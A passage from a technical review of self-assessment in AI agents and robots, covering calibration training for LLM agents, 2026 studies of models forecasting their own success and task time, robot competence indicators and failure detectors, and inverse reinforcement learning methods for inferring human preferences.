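The estimates so far come from models that had no special training in predicting whether their own attempts would succeed. Hathidara trained small agents to make these predictions, using an approach that resembles RLCR, the calibration reward for single answers, but applies to whole attempts.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. In each round of training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. At every step it wrote an action and a confidence $c$ that the attempt would eventually succeed. When the attempt ended, its outcome $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) became the label for all its steps. In the basic version, each step then earned

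$$r = \underbrace{1-(c-Y)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{0.1 \times 4c(1-c)}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{0.2\,e}_{\text{format}},$$

where $e$ is 1 if the agent wrote its confidence in the required form and 0 otherwise. On the calibration part, a confidence of 80% earns 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each step with the other attempts at the same task. The step's credit, called its advantage, is

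$$A = (Y - \bar{Y}) + (r - \bar{r}),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages over the group of six. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The first bracket rewards doing the task, and the second rewards forecasting the result. Hathidara ran 120 rounds of this.

The spread term is largest at 50% and keeps the agent from reporting only 0% or 100%. It has a cost, because it makes the reward slightly improper. If the true chance of success is $p$, the report with the highest expected reward is no longer $p$ but

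$$c^{*} = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}.$$

Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps were in successful attempts. At that rate, the best average report is about 18%, and the trained agent's average was 16%. Two other versions of the reward replaced this term with one that favoured reports far from the group's average. Agents trained with those versions had a mean confidence of about 8%, and their expected calibration error was roughly half that of the first trained agent.

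Across the four versions, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%. An agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.054, while the trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054.

The ranking results give a better idea of what else the agent learned. The comparisons below were introduced earlier to separate foresight from task difficulty and step position.

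| AUROC comparison | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| All tasks, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

After training, the agent was better at recognising tasks it would fail, and it recognised them sooner. When the untrained model always gave its most likely output, its confidence at the first step was exactly 50% on every task. After training, the first report already contained some information about the task. But training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On tasks with mixed results both before and after training, scores for this ability fell slightly in all four versions of the agent, though each version had only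 7 to 13 such tasks and the falls could be chance.

Hathidara traces this to the labels. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step gets the same label, so the calibration reward lowers confidence on the whole task. The agent can learn to tell good attempts from bad ones only when a group includes both successes and failures.

The practical gain was therefore modest. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after. But selecting the half of tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps would have worked no better than before training, when 36% of the selected tasks succeeded. Training did not noticeably change the agent's overall success rate.

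In TextWorld, another text environment, the trained agent did get better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. A comparison with an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format could not confirm that the calibration reward caused the gain. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in ALFWorld, overall AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which is within the margin of error. These models are small by 2026 standards, and each ALFWorld version had a single training run, so the method's value for a frontier agent is unknown.

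### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full set of measurements from either Barkan and colleagues or Kaddour and colleagues on the leading models released since mid-2026. Three papers from October 2026 come close in different ways.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before they acted. On one benchmark, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, all the models lowered their predictions, but the gaps still grew by 2 or 3 points. The larger model was much less overconfident than the small ones, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

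*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well several current frontier models forecast research results. Each model read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments, set a numerical threshold for each result and estimated the chance of passing it. Other agents then ran the experiments, 415 in all. This is only partly a test of self-knowledge, because the models were predicting the results of experiments they didn't run themselves.

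GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave ones that were too low. The models' average Brier score was 0.192, better than the 0.240 from a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers passed. But Luna scored 0.251, worse than the roughly 0.21 it would have scored by predicting its own 29% pass rate every time.

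Designing the experiments gave the models no measurable advantage in forecasting. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and written the proposals. Their Brier scores differed by 0.006, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Kanke points out that each proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, which may have given the fresh copy most of what the designer knew.

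In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to forecast how long tasks would take them, then timed them on 222 tasks. Here the agents were too pessimistic. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median actual time was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3.8, Astra's by 2.9 and Fable's by 2.6.

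The agents estimated the length of a finished run much more accurately when they could see their own records. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the true time. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, but all three models had relied heavily on the written record to judge how long they had worked.

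## How robots assess their own competence

A robot that plans with an explicit model of the world can estimate its chance of success by simulating its plan thousands of times before it moves and counting how often the result is acceptable. A robot controlled by a network trained on demonstrations often has no such model, so its confidence estimate has to come from the network's outputs or from a separate monitor.

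### Five indicators for a robot that plans

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the framework that Israelsen and colleagues illustrate with the doughnut truck, gives a planning robot five indicators of its competence. For each indicator, a person sets a standard and the robot measures how far it exceeds or falls short of that standard.

| Indicator | What it measures | State of development |
|---|---|---|
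| Outcome assessment | Whether the plan's likely results are good enough | Formula, tested in simulation |
| Solver quality | How the plan compares with one from a stronger planner | Formula, tested in simulation |
| Model quality | How well the robot's model predicts real events | Proposals |
| Alignment quality | How well the model and reward match the user's intent | Proposals |
| Past experience | How this robot and others have done on similar tasks | Proposals |

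A system can score high on one indicator and low on another. For example, a truck on its first delivery would score low on experience, but it would score high on alignment if its reward function matched the dispatcher's wishes perfectly.

### Whether the likely results are good enough

To assess outcomes, the truck simulates its plan many times and records the total reward $z$ of each run. The evaluator chooses the lowest acceptable total, $z^*$. The truck then calculates its average surplus over that standard and its average shortfall below it, called the upper and lower partial moments:

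$$\text{UPM} = \mathbb{E}[\max(z - z^*, 0)], \qquad \text{LPM} = \mathbb{E}[\max(z^* - z, 0)].$$

The indicator combines them into a number between −1 and 1,

$$I_O = \frac{\text{UPM}^k - \text{LPM}^k}{\text{UPM}^k + \text{LPM}^k},$$

where $k$ controls how steeply the score changes near zero. With $k = 1$, the top line is just the average reward minus the standard.

The rewards given earlier were −100 for each step on the road, −1000 for being caught and +1000 for arriving. If the standard is zero, the truck has to arrive within ten steps without being caught to meet it. Suppose it arrives after four steps in 60% of simulated runs, for a total of 600. In the other 40%, the gang catches it after three steps, for a total of −1300. The surplus is 0.6 × 600 = 360 and the shortfall is 0.4 × 1300 = 520, so the score is −0.18. The score is negative even though the truck usually succeeds, because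 the shortfall from its failures is larger than the surplus from its successes.

In 10,000 simulated runs of a typical delivery, Israelsen and colleagues found that the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the score was below zero. The truck was using the best possible plan for its model, so the low score was due to the roads and starting positions. The score was −1 on a map with no way past the gang and well above zero on a map with several escape routes.

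If the evaluator ignores the size of each surplus or shortfall and counts only how often the truck meets the standard, then with $k = 1$ the score becomes $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance of success. A score of 0.2 would then mean a 60% chance, which an evaluator could check with the Brier score. The full score also depends on the sizes, so it can't be read as a chance of success. For example, a 99% chance of gaining 10 points with a 1% chance of losing 330 scores 0.5, and so does a 10% chance of gaining 270 with a 90% chance of losing 10. A dispatcher would probably want to know which of these risks the truck faced, and the score alone doesn't show that.

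### Whether a better planner would do better

A poor score can also mean that the truck ran out of time to plan. Israelsen and colleagues stopped a planner early on the map with several escape routes. Every simulated run of its unfinished plan ended below zero, so the outcome score was −1. The score was correct for that plan, but a dispatcher might have concluded that nobody could make the delivery.

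The solver-quality indicator is meant to distinguish these cases. Ideally, it would compare the truck's plan with the best possible one, but that plan isn't available, so Israelsen and colleagues use a plan from a "trusted" planner that has more time or computing power. Running the trusted planner on the truck would be impractical, so engineers run it in advance on many training tasks. They then train a model to predict the mean and spread of the rewards the trusted planner would earn on a new task, based on features such as the number of intersections. For the doughnut truck, they used 341 randomly generated road networks.

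Let the truck's own planner have mean reward $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$, and the trusted planner $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$. If both reward distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the Hellinger distance $H$ measures how little they overlap:

$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_C\sigma_T}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_C-\mu_T)^2}{4(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2)}\right).$$

This distance has no sign and takes no account of how large rewards usually are. The indicator adds both:

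$$M = \text{sgn}(\mu_C-\mu_T)\,\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_C-\mu_T|}{r_H-r_L}}\;H, \qquad I_S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}},$$

where $r_H$ and $r_L$ are the highest and lowest total rewards in the training data. (The paper prints the difference in means the other way round and divides $M$ by 5, but its worked values fit the version given here.) A score of 1 means that the two planners are equally good, and 0 means that the truck's planner is far worse.

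Suppose the truck's planner averages 100 points and the trusted planner 400, each with a standard deviation of 300, and rewards in the training data span 4,000 points. Then $H$ is about 0.34 and $I_S$ about 0.77. The score depends heavily on the span. In one constructed example, the same pair of reward distributions scores 0.667 when rewards span 5 points and 0.002 when they span 0.05.

Israelsen and colleagues tested the indicator on planners that simulate possible moves to a fixed depth. On a network of 13 intersections, a planner that looked one move ahead scored 0.41 against a trusted planner that looked nine ahead, while those that looked four or more ahead scored at least 0.92. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, a planner that looked ten ahead scored only 0.43. A depth that worked well on the small network was therefore much too short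 for the large one. Oddly, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the large network. They suggest that planners that looked slightly further ahead lost points by waiting to avoid the gang.

These comparisons ran both planners directly. On a real truck, the score would also depend on how well the trained model predicts the trusted planner's rewards on unfamiliar roads.

### What the formulas take for granted

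Both formulas rely on simulations from the truck's own model. Suppose fuel becomes expensive, so the gang stops chasing trucks and instead waits in ambush where escape is difficult. The simulations will still contain the old chases, so the truck may report high confidence in a route that leads into the ambush.

An indicator of model quality would calculate how probable the truck's recorded events were under the model. Standard statistical tests can do this for simple models, but a truck has no records of a road network it has never driven. Past experience could fill part of this gap, because another company's truck may already have encountered the ambush.

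Alignment quality is harder still to assess. Israelsen and colleagues divide it into correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the reward ranks outcomes as the user would, and they think existing methods for checking reward functions could be adapted to measure it. Coverage is whether the model includes everything the user cares about, and they know of no technique that measures it. For example, if a dispatcher wants the truck to avoid potholes but the truck's states don't record potholes, no reward can express that preference. Israelsen and colleagues speculate that language models could help draw out and confirm a user's goals. Any measure would also have to give equal scores to the infinitely many different models that describe the task equally well.

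This is the same gap as in the earlier example of the person who wanted cups kept close to the table, and it limits what the finished indicators can establish. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* explains that the work on outcomes and solver quality assumed the other factors were ideal, including that the robot perfectly understood the user's intent. In terms of the sum at the start, outcome assessment addresses the chance of satisfying a given preference, but not the chance that it is the right preference.

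### Checking assumptions while the robot works

A forecast made before the task can't account for a camera that fails halfway through. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues have the robot keep checking whether the conditions its programs rely on still hold.

One simulated robot drives through a maze to its charger with the help of an overhead camera. Its mapping program assumes that the images are up to date and that only the charger is red. Its path planner assumes that nothing else moves, and its controller assumes that the robot goes straight when commanded to. The designers write a small program, called an alignment checker, for nearly every assumption. ("Alignment" here means the fit between the robot's programs and their surroundings, not fit with the user's intent.) They also write progress checkers, which track measures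 such as average speed and the share of the distance covered. These can detect problems whose causes the designers didn't anticipate.

To turn the readings into a probability, the robot uses its past runs. At time $t$, the planner estimates the time still needed if all goes well, $C_t$. Each moment of a past run that took a total time $T$ has a known delay factor

$$\eta = \frac{T - t}{C_t}.$$

In a new run, the robot finds the past moments whose readings were most like the present ones. Each of these neighbours $n$ predicts a finishing time of $t + C_t\,\eta_n$. The chance of finishing within the limit $T_{\max}$ is the total weight of the neighbours that predict it,

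$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_n w_n\,\mathbf{1}[\,t + C_t\,\eta_n \le T_{\max}\,],$$

where closer neighbours get larger weights and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the robot has been driving for 60 seconds, its planner estimates another 40, and the time limit is 150 seconds. Three neighbours have delay factors of 1.2, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted finishing times are therefore 108, 140 and 180 seconds. The first two are within the limit and their weights add up to 0.8, so the estimated chance of success is 80%.

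Cao and colleagues ran the maze robot 41 times in each of four mazes, with varying amounts of camera noise, camera distortion and wheel trouble. The more violations per second the checkers detected, the longer the robot took, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.89 across the mazes. The researchers trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on the other two. In a second simulation, a robot moved around a grid with a partly mistaken picture of its world. The training runs contained at most one kind of mistake, and the test runs contained two.

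The third study used a physical Sawyer robot arm, which had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. The researchers altered the camera settings in 20 of the 30 training runs and 20 of the 30 test runs.

Cao and colleagues plot AUROC over time without stating exact values. In all three studies, the estimates separated successes from failures well by halfway through the time limit. The maze robot's and the arm's estimates did so much sooner than the grid robot's, because their cameras showed the whole workspace at once. These results show how well the estimates rank successes above failures, but not whether they are calibrated. The physical test was small, and its camera faults were the same kind as those in training.

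The researchers then changed the conditions partway through some runs. The table compares predictors that used only one type of checker.

| Change | Setting | Alignment checkers only | Progress checkers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise starts after 60 seconds | Simulated maze | Estimate falls at once | Estimate falls slowly |
| Camera noise stops after 60 seconds | Simulated maze | Estimate rises almost at once | Estimate rises slowly |
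| Wheel damage after 60 seconds | Simulated maze | Wrongly predicts success for a long time | Wrongly predicts success for a long time |
| Camera colours and brightness change after 54 seconds | Physical arm | Estimate falls quickly | Estimate falls quickly |
| A person keeps moving the blocks for the first 60 seconds | Physical arm | Wrongly predicts success | Predicts failure within 30 to 40 seconds, but recovers slowly |

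The wheel damage shows why detecting a problem isn't enough. The checkers detected it, but the fault was more than twice as severe as any in training, so the nearest past runs involved milder problems that the robot had overcome. With the moving blocks, the checker meant to detect movement on the table had failed, but the progress checkers still registered that the arm kept failing to pick anything up.

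In their 2024 paper, Israelsen and colleagues point out that this method is difficult because it requires checking assumptions one by one. A sophisticated robot may depend on a huge number of them, the checks could take more computation than the decisions themselves, and a designer can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. Cao and colleagues' experience partly supports this. The maze robot's programs took about 1,100 lines of code, and its self-assessment took over 2,700. But they also found that the sensor checkers alone predicted success well with much less work. Even so, designers who assemble a robot from other people's software may not know what assumptions it depends on.

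### Confidence in a learned policy

Listing assumptions is harder still for a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Its behaviour comes from training, so no programmer wrote down the conditions under which it should work. Zollo and Zemel looked for a confidence estimate in the outputs of four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on simulated tasks.

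All four models produce actions as tokens, much as a language model produces words. In OpenVLA, each token sets one dimension of the next movement, such as the rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. The model picks the likeliest token for each dimension. If $p_t^{(d)}$ is the probability of the token it picks for dimension $d$ at time $t$, the simplest confidence estimate is the average over all $D$ dimensions:

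$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} p_t^{(d)}.$$

An average probability can hide a low value for the one token that matters, just as it can in a sentence. If six dimensions have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper has 0.30, the average is 0.86, even though the robot may be about to drop the cup.

The model was trained only to predict the next action, so the average is also not the probability that the robot will finish the task. Zollo and Zemel expect the two to be related, since a robot in a familiar situation tends both to favour one action strongly and to succeed. But a robot that could pass an obstacle equally well on either side may split its probability between two good actions and look unsure, and one that has misread the scene may assign a high probability to a bad action.

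Zollo and Zemel tested whether robots' estimates of their own success matched their actual success rates, and found miscalibration. Whether a higher success rate goes with better calibration may depend on the model's architecture and training objective. The researchers also tracked calibration throughout a task and identified natural points at which someone could intervene.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model's confidence can change when "pick up the coffee cup" becomes "grab the mug", even though the task is the same. Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction several ways and averaged the VLA's confidence across the versions, while the robot still acted on the original wording. This consistently reduced calibration error across the models and tasks. Averaging removes noise from word choice but not errors that all the wordings share.

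**Rescaling each dimension.** Zollo and Zemel found that some dimensions of movement were systematically overconfident and others underconfident. One possible reason is that nearly every demonstration involves opening or closing the gripper, while fewer involve turning the wrist. Platt scaling, the two-constant correction described earlier, would treat all the dimensions alike if applied to their average. Zollo and Zemel instead fitted a separate pair of constants to each one:

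$$\tilde{c}_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma\bigl(\alpha_d\, p_t^{(d)} + \beta_d\bigr).$$

Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, this correction can change which attempts rank highest. Suppose one attempt has probabilities of 0.9 for the gripper and 0.5 for the wrist, and another has 0.6 and 0.9. The second has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.70. But if success in past attempts depended mostly on the gripper, the correction might change the first attempt's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6 and the second's to 0.4 and 0.65. The first attempt would then have the higher average, 0.75 against about 0.53. The correction may therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration, provided there are enough past attempts to fit all the constants.

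Some other VLAs generate continuous movements without action tokens, so they have no token probabilities to average. Both corrections could be adapted to these models if they supplied a suitable confidence estimate. Zollo and Zemel caution that applying their results to other designs and to physical robots will take substantial further work.

### Detecting a failure under way

A failure detector has to warn that an attempt is going wrong early enough for someone to stop the robot or help it, but it doesn't have to give a probability. Zollo and Zemel describe two approaches from 2025. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, monitors a VLA's internal activity, much like the activation classifiers used on language models, and is meant to work across different tasks. Xu and colleagues' detector trains only on successful attempts, so engineers don't have to collect examples of every way a robot can fail.

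Two figures measure a failure detector's accuracy: the share of failed attempts in which it raises an alarm, and the share of successful attempts in which it raises a false one. How useful its alarms are also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, and its detector catches 80% of the failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of the successes. It will raise 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so someone who stops the robot at every alarm will interrupt more good attempts than bad ones.

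Evaluators also need to measure false alarms per attempt, not just per check. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check will interrupt 63% of successful attempts if it checks 100 times and the errors are independent. Errors at neighbouring checks are usually correlated, so the true figure is lower. Raising the alarm threshold would also reduce it, but the detector would then raise alarms later and miss more failures.

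### Whether self-reports help people decide

*A Factor-Based Framework* describes an experiment in which 255 paid online participants acted as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. For each of 40 simulated deliveries, they decided only whether to send the truck. Depending on their group, they received a report on the likely outcomes, a report on solver quality, both reports or neither. The reports gave the truck's scores as ratings on a simple scale. Participants were rewarded if the truck arrived, penalized heavily if the gang caught it and penalized lightly if they cancelled the delivery.

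The reports strongly improved participants' total scores but had almost no effect on how long they took to decide. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the group that received both reports did significantly better than the others. Participants' stated trust in the truck rose only slightly. Israelsen and colleagues take this as a sign that people were adjusting their expectations to what the truck could do, and were not simply reassured by having a report. The scores are better evidence for that than the trust survey, because a good report should raise trust before an easy delivery and lower it before a hopeless one, so average trust need not change.

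Comparing people who received a report with people who received none doesn't show whether any report, even a meaningless one, would have made them think harder. A later study also tested randomly generated reports and had similar findings. Another used a physical robot, so that participants could see it succeed or fail, and again found that the reports helped. Together these studies covered navigation, search and delivery tasks.

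None of these comparisons measures how much the person contributed. A simple rule that sent the truck whenever its score passed some threshold might have done at least as well as the dispatchers. The delivery experiment also calculated its scores on the assumption that the truck's model is right. People who rely on such scores will do well as long as that assumption holds, but if the gang has changed its habits, they could send the truck into an ambush.

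## Inferring what people want from demonstrations

The simplest way for a robot to learn which way around the desk its owner wants the cup carried is to copy the owner. Behavioural cloning treats demonstrations as labelled examples and trains a network to predict the person's action from the situation. It needs no reward function or model of the world. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list two early successes: ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a vehicle, and a 1992 program that learned to fly in a flight simulator. OpenVLA, described earlier, also learns by predicting the next demonstrated action.

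The weakness of copying is that small errors compound. Suppose a cloned arm carrying a cup makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 while it is in familiar positions. If it always recovered at once, a 100-step carry would contain 0.1 bad steps on average. But if the first mistake takes the cup somewhere the owner never held it, leaving the arm nothing to copy, and every later step is bad too, the average rises to about 5. In a 200-step carry it is about 19, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. This is a pessimistic case, and errors would compound less if the demonstrations included recoveries from mistakes.

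Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated actions and then plans with it. A robot that has drifted off course can plan its way back from a position nobody demonstrated if its reward function and its model of its own movements are accurate at that position. Four papers set out the main approaches: Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and Ziebart and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008).

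| Method | Input | Objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | The person's whole policy or sampled demonstrations | A reward under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin | One reward function |
| Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations, known features, a planner | A policy whose features add up to the same totals as the person's | A set of policies, or a mixture of them |
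| Ramachandran and Amir | Demonstrations, transitions, prior probabilities, a noise level | The probability of each reward function given the behaviour | A distribution over reward functions |
| Ziebart and colleagues | Demonstrations, known features, transitions | The most random behaviour that matches the person's features | One set of reward weights and a policy |

### Ng and Russell: a reward that makes the person right

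Ng and Russell start from the assumption that the person acts optimally. No single change of action should then lead to a better future. Slides from Brown University (2024) give the condition in a form equivalent to

$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_{\pi}$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities under the person's policy and under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state if the person keeps following their policy, so the condition compares the expected value of the next state under the person's action with that under $a$.

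The all-zero reward satisfies all these inequalities. To choose a more useful reward, Ng and Russell maximise the gap between the person's action and the next best one, minus a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the rewards. All the terms are linear or can be made so, so a standard linear programming solver can solve the problem quickly.

The cup shows how much the answer depends on these added preferences. If the owner takes the long route, and the task is just one choice between two routes, the program maximises

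$$R_{\text{long}} - R_{\text{short}} - \lambda\bigl(|R_{\text{long}}| + |R_{\text{short}}|\bigr).$$

Suppose the designer limits each reward to between −10 and 10. If the penalty is below 1, the best solution assigns 10 to the long route and −10 to the short one. If the penalty is above 1, it assigns zero to both. The ranking of the routes comes from the owner, but the strength of the preference comes entirely from the designer's settings.

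Assuming that people choose optimally also makes ordinary human inconsistency hard to explain. If an owner takes the long route nine times and the short route once, and both choices were optimal, the owner must value the two routes equally. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues object to margin methods in general on similar grounds: real demonstrations are noisy, and the features always leave out something the person cared about, so there may be no reward under which the demonstration is clearly better than the alternatives.

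### Abbeel and Ng: matching the features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform nearly as well as the person without identifying the reward. They use the same kind of weighted sum as in the cup example, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with features known in advance. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of those features that it collects on average,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right],$$

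and its value is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the robot's feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the person's, then its value is within $\epsilon$ too, whatever the weights are, so long as their absolute values add up to no more than 1. The algorithm works towards such a match:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
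3. Stop if that margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. They also prove that, with $k$ features, the result is within $\epsilon$ of the person's performance with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$m = \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

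For four features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% certainty and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total, this comes to about 4,060 demonstrations. In practice the method can work with far fewer. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including "nice", which avoided other cars, and "nasty", which hit as many as possible. The nasty demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned driver about 13%. They matched less closely on lane position, with the demonstrator in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learned driver 32%. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. Because there was no true reward to compare against, Abbeel and Ng could judge the imitation only by its features and how it looked.

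The weights made intuitive sense, but the theory does not guarantee this. The method also produces a list of policies, so a designer has to test them and pick one, or let the robot draw one at random at the start of each run so that the averages match the owner's. Very different behaviours can have the same average. If the owner always passes 30 cm from the laptop, a robot that goes straight over it half the time and passes at 60 cm the other half has the same average distance. Under a linear reward the two behaviours are equally good, even though the owner would object if the robot spilled liquid on the keyboard.

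### Ramachandran and Amir: a probability for each preference

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the search for one reward with Bayes' rule, applied to every candidate reward as in the first cup example. The probability of the person's behaviour under each reward comes from the Boltzmann-rational model,

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a;R)\bigr)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a';R)\bigr)},$$

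where $Q^{*}$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ controls how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose the long route is worth −2 to any owner because of the extra time. The short route is worth −5 to an owner who cares about the laptop and −1 to one who doesn't. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of taking the long route is

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-5}} = 0.95 \;\text{ if the owner cares,} \qquad \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-1}} = 0.27 \;\text{ if not.}$$

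The first cup example simply assumed such figures, whereas here they follow from the rewards. If the robot begins with even odds, one long route raises the probability that the owner cares to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.78,$$

and a second long route raises it to 0.93.

A short route would be much stronger evidence. An owner who cares takes it only 5% of the time, so seeing it once would cut the probability that the owner cares from 0.50 to 0.06. After one long and one short route, the probability is 0.19. The short route outweighs the long one because owners who care hardly ever take it, while the long route is fairly common even among owners who don't care.

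With two possible preferences, the robot can do this calculation directly. With continuous weights on many features, there are too many candidates to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through them. It proposes a small change to the reward, works out the optimal behaviour again, and accepts or rejects the change so that it visits each reward in proportion to its probability. The replanning makes this slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speeds it up by walking through the values of actions instead, because calculating a reward from those values takes much less computation than calculating the values from a reward.

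The Bayesian approach also reveals an assumption in Ng and Russell's earlier method. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir proved that the earlier method finds the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most places.

### What beta assumes

The update from 0.50 to 0.78 depends on $\beta$ as much as on anything the owner did.

| $\beta$ | Long route if the owner cares | Long route if not | Probability of caring after one long route | After two |
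|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 10 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, so demonstrations carry no information. When $\beta$ is large, the person almost always takes the best option. With $\beta = 0.1$, the robot would need to see 14 long routes in a row to be as sure as it would be after two with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, a single detour around a lamp would convince the robot that the owner cares about the laptop.

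Whether a value of $\beta$ is high or low depends on the scale of the rewards. The formula contains only the product of the two, so lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as dividing every reward by ten. A designer who sets $\beta = 1$ assumes that people choosing between two options pick the better one 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher, and 95% of the time when it is three points higher.

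The model also assumes that large mistakes are rarer than small ones, and that a single value of $\beta$ applies throughout. Merker and colleagues' point about limited attention challenges the second assumption. The calculation for two routes also assumes that each choice is independent. If the owner went round twice because the same lamp was blocking the way, the robot learns nothing new from the second trip, but the formula still raises the probability to 0.93.

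Researchers can estimate $\beta$ by watching people do tasks whose rewards are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that fit the noise level or other parts of a behaviour model in this way. But an owner's $\beta$ on a test task may differ from their $\beta$ in daily life, for example at seven in the morning.

### Ziebart and colleagues: maximum entropy

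Many different policies can match a person's feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random of them, on the principle that a model should not build in any pattern the data don't require. Where the outcome of each action is certain, this gives every whole route $\xi$ a probability of

$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp\bigl(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\bigr)}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp\bigl(w \cdot \phi(\xi')\bigr)}.$$

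This is the Boltzmann model again, now applied to complete routes and with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. Finding the most random policy that matches the features turns out to be the same problem as finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Each round of training plans backwards to get a policy from the current weights, simulates forwards to get that policy's feature totals, and then corrects the weights by the difference:

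$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{person}} - \mu_{w}).$$

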